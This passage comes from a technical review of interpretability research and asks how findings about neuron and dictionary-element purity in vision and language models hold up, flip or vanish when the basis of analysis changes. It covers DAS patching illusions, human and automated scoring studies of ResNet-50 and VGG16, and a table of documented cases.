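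Such directions are probably common in MLP activations. GPT-2 Small's blocks have 3,072 neurons but only 768 output coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the block's output. Activations can still vary with the input along those dimensions, so a search has many of them to combine with an unused pathway. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where a patch can't bypass the main route through the network, and checking how later components use the direction.

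Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that ordinary distributed representations often extend into dimensions that later weights ignore. In the three-neuron example, they apply the test to the third neuron's axis, which everyone agrees is genuine. Keeping only the usable part of that axis, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

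This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length one. If it is rescaled to length one, as in the original experiments, patching gives the full output of 5. Patching along the spurious direction then also gives 5, because only one direction affects the output in this example. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones in larger networks.

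Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the MLP result is that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding almost nothing. A large fall in preference can leave the model's answer unchanged. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and so could easily overfit. These objections weaken the evidence that DAS often misleads careful users, but they don't affect the three-neuron example, where the patch produces exactly the intended output through a neuron that is otherwise always zero.

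Causal tests of neurons can also create unusual activations. Multiplying the state-capitals neurons by −4 may produce values that never occur on real text, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it normally answers. Mean ablation keeps each neuron at a moderate value, but the network may never produce that combination of values. A more convincing test would combine patches between real inputs with evidence that earlier layers write the information along the proposed direction and later layers use it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the direction in the residual stream.

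## How often findings reverse when the basis changes

Many claims about concept purity are comparisons, for example between two models, two layers or two kinds of unit. Researchers usually make such a comparison in only one basis, and another basis might give a different result.

Suppose units in model A score 80% on a purity test and units in model B score 75%, both measured along neuron axes. Measuring in a learned dictionary instead could reverse the order (82% for A and 88% for B), remove the difference (86% for both), or preserve it while making both models look purer (90% for A and 85% for B). Changing the basis can also produce a difference between models that had the same score along neuron axes.

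Noise can also reverse findings. If the true gap between two models equals one standard error of the measured gap, a study has an 84% chance of putting them in the right order. Two independent studies using the same basis would then disagree on the order about 27% of the time. To show that the basis matters, researchers have to show that the gap changed between bases by more than chance would explain.

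### The lack of a systematic survey

No published survey seems to recompute a broad set of findings in several bases and count the reversals. The closest equivalent is *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which varied seven choices other than the basis, such as the ablation method and the evaluation metric, when searching for GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification. Mahale summarized each resulting circuit by its size and the layers that matter most. The summaries differed for 73.2% of pairs of settings. The most common summary placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

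All the circuits were built from the same attention heads and MLP blocks, so this rate doesn't measure how often findings reverse when the basis changes. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. Disagreement fell to 27.1% when Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size.

Controlling for circuit size even reversed a comparison with random circuits. With all sizes pooled, statements about the discovered circuits differed more often than statements about random ones (73.2% against 67.7%), but among circuits of equal size they differed less often (27.5% against 42.3%). Comparisons between bases with different numbers of units could be misleading for the same reason.

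Without a survey, there are only selected examples, and the share that end in a reversal doesn't show how common reversals are. Researchers are probably more likely to write a paper about a reversal than about a result that stayed the same, and many never try a second basis. Arora and colleagues point out that a 2025 study by Ameisen and colleagues, which traced circuits using a learned dictionary, didn't report what the same tracing method finds with neurons. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking it against other levels of description, such as whole populations of neurons.

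### Comparing image models along neuron axes

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image models using individual units only. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Participants chose correctly around 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing, and most of the differences between models were not significant. None of the newer or larger models beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

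Zimmermann and colleagues explicitly assumed that features line up with individual units. They argued that participants' better-than-chance scores gave this assumption some support, but accepted that the scores don't rule out other ways of encoding features. The scores also cover only the extremes of each unit's range. In two models, accuracy dropped sharply when the new images came from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top.

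In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a formula:

1. For each of the two new images, compute its average visual similarity to the strongly activating images, minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the correct image and Δ₋ for the other.
2. Estimate the probability of a correct choice as σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ is the logistic function, as in a logistic probe, and α is a constant fitted to human answers.
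3. Average this probability over 20 trials to get the unit's score.

The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 across units, close to the estimated maximum of about 0.82 given the noise in the human data. This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

### ResNet-50 and VGG16 with dictionary elements

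In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) quote automated scores of 89.27% for VGG16, an older image classifier, and 87.40% for ResNet-50, and argue that which model ranks higher depends on the basis. Their March 2026 revision reports three experiments, for which they recruited 481 participants. They tested 80 neurons from each model and paired each with one dictionary element, found by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary elements.

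The first experiment used ResNet-50 and the same kind of trial as the 2023 study. Participants were right 83.5% of the time with dictionary elements and 78.8% with neurons. But people can sometimes solve such a trial without understanding the unit. For example, if the weakly activating images show monkeys and so does one of the two new images, participants can infer that the other new image is the answer.

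To block this shortcut, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating images for their second experiment that had the same category labels as the strongly activating ones. Where this wasn't possible, they chose images from a broader category that covered both. They dropped the one unit for which neither option worked. The third experiment applied the same procedure to VGG16.

| Model | Dictionary elements | Neurons | Gap in points |
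|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 |
| VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 |

Dictionary elements did significantly better in both models. In ResNet-50, their advantage grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points with the new images, so the shortcut is unlikely to explain it. After looking through the trials, however, the researchers judged that they had only partly removed the shortcut.

With dictionary elements, ResNet-50 led VGG16 by 3.6 points, a significant difference (p = 0.016). With neurons, VGG16 led by 0.9 points, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.71). Both p-values match one-sided tests of whether ResNet-50 is better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.03 and 0.58, so only the first difference would still be significant.

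Within this study, a difference appeared but the order didn't reliably flip. The order did flip between studies, with VGG16 ahead on the automated neuron score and ResNet-50 ahead in people's answers about dictionary elements. But the studies differed in more than the basis. One used a formula to score nearly every unit, while the other used people to score 80 per model, and they chose the weakly activating images differently.

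The better test is whether the gap between the models changed with the basis. It shifted by 4.5 points in ResNet-50's favour, and combining the four reported 95% intervals gives a margin of error of about 3.1 points. This suggests a real change, but the true margin is wider. The reported intervals are about as narrow as they would be if all of the roughly 2,600 answers in each condition were independent, and answers from the same person or about the same unit are not. Colin and colleagues don't report a test of this shift.

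### Superposition and depth

Colin and colleagues attribute the result to greater superposition in ResNet-50, which would make its neurons a worse guide to what it encodes. As evidence, they measured how closely dictionary elements align with neuron axes. For an element d with weights on p neurons, the measure is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the vector's length. It is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and 0 if the weight is spread evenly. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

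A low value can occur without superposition. The two-neuron French-and-law layer has no superposition, but its French direction scores 0. Colin and colleagues are more careful in the abstract of the 2026 journal version, where they describe ResNet-50's representations as "potentially more superposed".

Purity also increased with depth in the dictionary basis. The correlation between a unit's accuracy and its layer's position was 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correcting for multiple tests. But in a rough test with about 80 units in each group, the dictionary and neuron correlations didn't differ significantly in either model, so these results don't show that the trend differs between bases.

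Using the automated score on far more units, Zimmermann and colleagues found that purity along neuron axes also rose with depth for most layer types, apart from a dip near the start and a drop at the end. The trend may therefore exist in both bases but be easier to detect with dictionary elements. Depth trends from automated scores need some caution, though, because the scores' accuracy can vary with depth. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports that a score based on an older similarity measure matched human judgements better in early layers.

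### How the design could favour the dictionary

Colin and colleagues didn't fit one dictionary to each layer. They fitted a separate one for every neuron:

1. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most.
2. They applied NMF to the whole layer's activations on those images, which gave ten elements.
3. They kept the element that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
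4. They ranked the neuron's 2,500 most activating and 400 least activating images by that element, and used this ranking to choose images for the trials.

Suppose a neuron's 300 images are 180 cat faces and 120 car fronts. The neuron's trials will mix the two, but the third step will probably select an element for cat faces, whose trials will show only cats. The researchers then score the neuron on the whole mixture but the dictionary only on the largest part of it. They don't test the element for cars or the other eight, some of which they expected to capture only noise. The 85.1% therefore describes selected elements, and a typical element might score lower.

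They considered other ways of choosing a dictionary element. Picking one at random would sometimes have selected noise, which would be unfair to the dictionary. Picking the one with the most influence on the model's output would have been unfair to the neurons, which they hadn't chosen that way. Their compromise is reasonable for testing whether a neuron's top images contain a purer pattern, but less suitable for deciding which basis better describes a layer.

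The factorization may also work partly by grouping similar images. NMF finds patterns that recur in the layer's whole activation vector, so images that score highly on one element probably resemble one another in many respects. Sorting the 300 images into clusters and showing people the largest cluster might raise accuracy just as much, without identifying a direction that the network uses. The study has no control that replaces the ten fitted elements with ten random non-negative directions and keeps the other steps the same. This matters because the partly frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues came surprisingly close to fully trained ones on several tests.

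The fourth step has mixed effects. Most of the images available for an element were already in the neuron's top 5%, so an image usually had to activate both the neuron and the element. This probably made the images more alike, but it also excluded any images elsewhere in the dataset that would have illustrated the element better.

Using a gradient-based method, the researchers estimated that the elements influenced ResNet-50's output about as much as the neurons did, and VGG16's output slightly more.

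Dictionaries fitted to a whole layer avoid the selection problem. Zimmermann and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of GoogLeNet and one of ResNet-50, then rated the SAEs' elements with their automated score. In GoogLeNet, the SAEs showed no clear gain, scoring between about 0.90 and 0.92 against an average of 0.912 for the original units. In ResNet-50, the score rose from 0.854 for the original units to as much as 0.922 for an SAE with ten times as many units.

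This supports the claim that a dictionary can help with ResNet-50, but not that it always helps. It is also another case where a difference vanishes, because GoogLeNet's layer was 0.058 ahead along neuron axes but has no lead when each layer is described by its best SAE. However, those SAEs were the best of several, and the ResNet-50 scores ranged from 0.892 to 0.922 depending on the sparsity setting.

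### Reversals without a change of basis

A ranking can also reverse when the basis stays the same. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 task but replaced the strongly activating example images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, presumably because people could still use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer.

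In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new chance levels leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. This reversal depends on correcting for chance by subtraction. ResNet-50 could score at most 40 points above its chance level, while ViT-B/32 could score up to 46.4 above its own. As a share of these available points, the two scores are almost equal, at 57.5% and 56.9%.

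Chance levels could also differ between neurons and dictionary elements, and nobody has measured them for the dictionary elements in the ResNet-50 and VGG16 experiments. Matching image categories should reduce this problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

Whether ResNet or VGG ranks higher also depends on the score. The Network Dissection project page ranks ResNet first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The automated score of Zimmermann and colleagues puts VGG16 above ResNet-50, and GoogLeNet above all 834 other models. Both rankings use neuron axes, but Network Dissection counts how many labelled concepts a layer's units detect, while the automated score averages how similar each unit's top images are. The disagreement between the 2024 study and the dictionary experiments could therefore have arisen without a change of basis.

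### A finding that survives

The conclusion that more capable models don't have purer units seems to hold in an SAE basis too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested SAE elements from six vision transformers. In the main task, people studied examples of what activates an element, then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to respond. A model's score on this task did not correlate significantly with its classification accuracy (correlation = −0.48, p = 0.33).

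The SAE study covered only six models, so a correlation between purity and accuracy would have to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. Its result is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated, and its estimate is close to the −0.5 found across 835 models along neuron axes. Purity shows no sign of improving with accuracy in either basis, but the SAE study is too small to show whether it declines. The studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the basis.

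### Documented cases

The table lists these cases and others from earlier sections. For findings about a single model, "weakens" means the result is less pronounced in the new basis.

| Finding in the original basis | New basis | Outcome | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and VGG16 are about equal (Colin and colleagues) | NMF elements | Difference appears | One element chosen from ten |
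| VGG16 is purer than ResNet-50 (Zimmermann and colleagues) | NMF elements | Order flips | Score, units, images |
| A GoogLeNet layer is purer than a ResNet-50 layer (Zimmermann and colleagues) | SAE elements | Difference vanishes | Number of units, choice of SAE |
| Better classifiers don't have purer units (Zimmermann and colleagues) | SAE elements | Survives | Score, models, layers |
| AlexNet has more concept detectors if trained on Places365 than on ImageNet (Zhou and colleagues) | Random rotation | Difference shrinks | Nothing |
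| ResNet-50's units match many labelled concepts (Godfrey and colleagues) | Random rotation | Weakens | Nothing |
| A few residual stream coordinates are far larger than the rest (Elhage and colleagues) | Random rotation | Vanishes | Nothing |
| Single neurons detect compound words (Gurnee and colleagues) | Random mixtures | Weakens | Nothing |
| A neuron's top images look alike (Szegedy and colleagues) | Random directions | Survives | Nothing |
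| A neuron's top sentences share a pattern (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | Random directions | Survives | Nothing |
| Units in separate language models correlate (de Varda and colleagues) | Random rotation | Survives, slightly weaker | Nothing |
| Pythia-70M's residual stream axes have low explanation scores (Cunningham and colleagues) | SAE elements | Scores rise, mostly in early layers | Thresholds, number of units |
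| Claude 3 Sonnet's neurons are hard to explain (*Scaling Monosemanticity*) | SAE elements | Scores rise | Place of reading, thresholds, number of units |
| SAE circuits are far smaller than neuron circuits (Marks and colleagues) | MLP activations as the neurons | Difference nearly vanishes | Place of reading, ranking method, model |
| Principal components are easier to explain than DINOv2's coordinates (Bağcı and colleagues) | Still PCA | Order flips | Number of components kept |

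The Claude 3 Sonnet entry comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which compared 100 random SAE elements with 100 random MLP neurons. Explanation scores based on Claude 3 Opus were significantly higher for the SAE elements. But the SAE was trained on the residual stream, while the neurons came from the MLP layer before it, so some of the difference might come from the location rather than the choice of directions.

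### Which reversals are due to the basis alone

Seven of the cases changed only the basis, and all seven compared the network's own axes with random ones. They show that changing the axes is enough to remove a finding or shrink a difference between models, but none shows that it is enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Both ranking reversals in the table involve something other than a change of basis. The one for principal components needs no change of basis, because it depends only on whether the researchers keep the first quarter of the components or all of them.

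Whether a finding holds after a change of basis also depends on how it was measured. Results based on top examples held up with random directions, while those based on concept matching and word detection weakened.

Among the comparisons with learned directions, the one between ResNet-50 and VGG16 is probably the best controlled, since the task and the number of units were the same in both bases. The choice of one element from ten remains a possible confound. Fitting ICA to a whole layer could avoid that choice without adding units. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen ICA components would help show whether ResNet-50's lead depends on the directions themselves.
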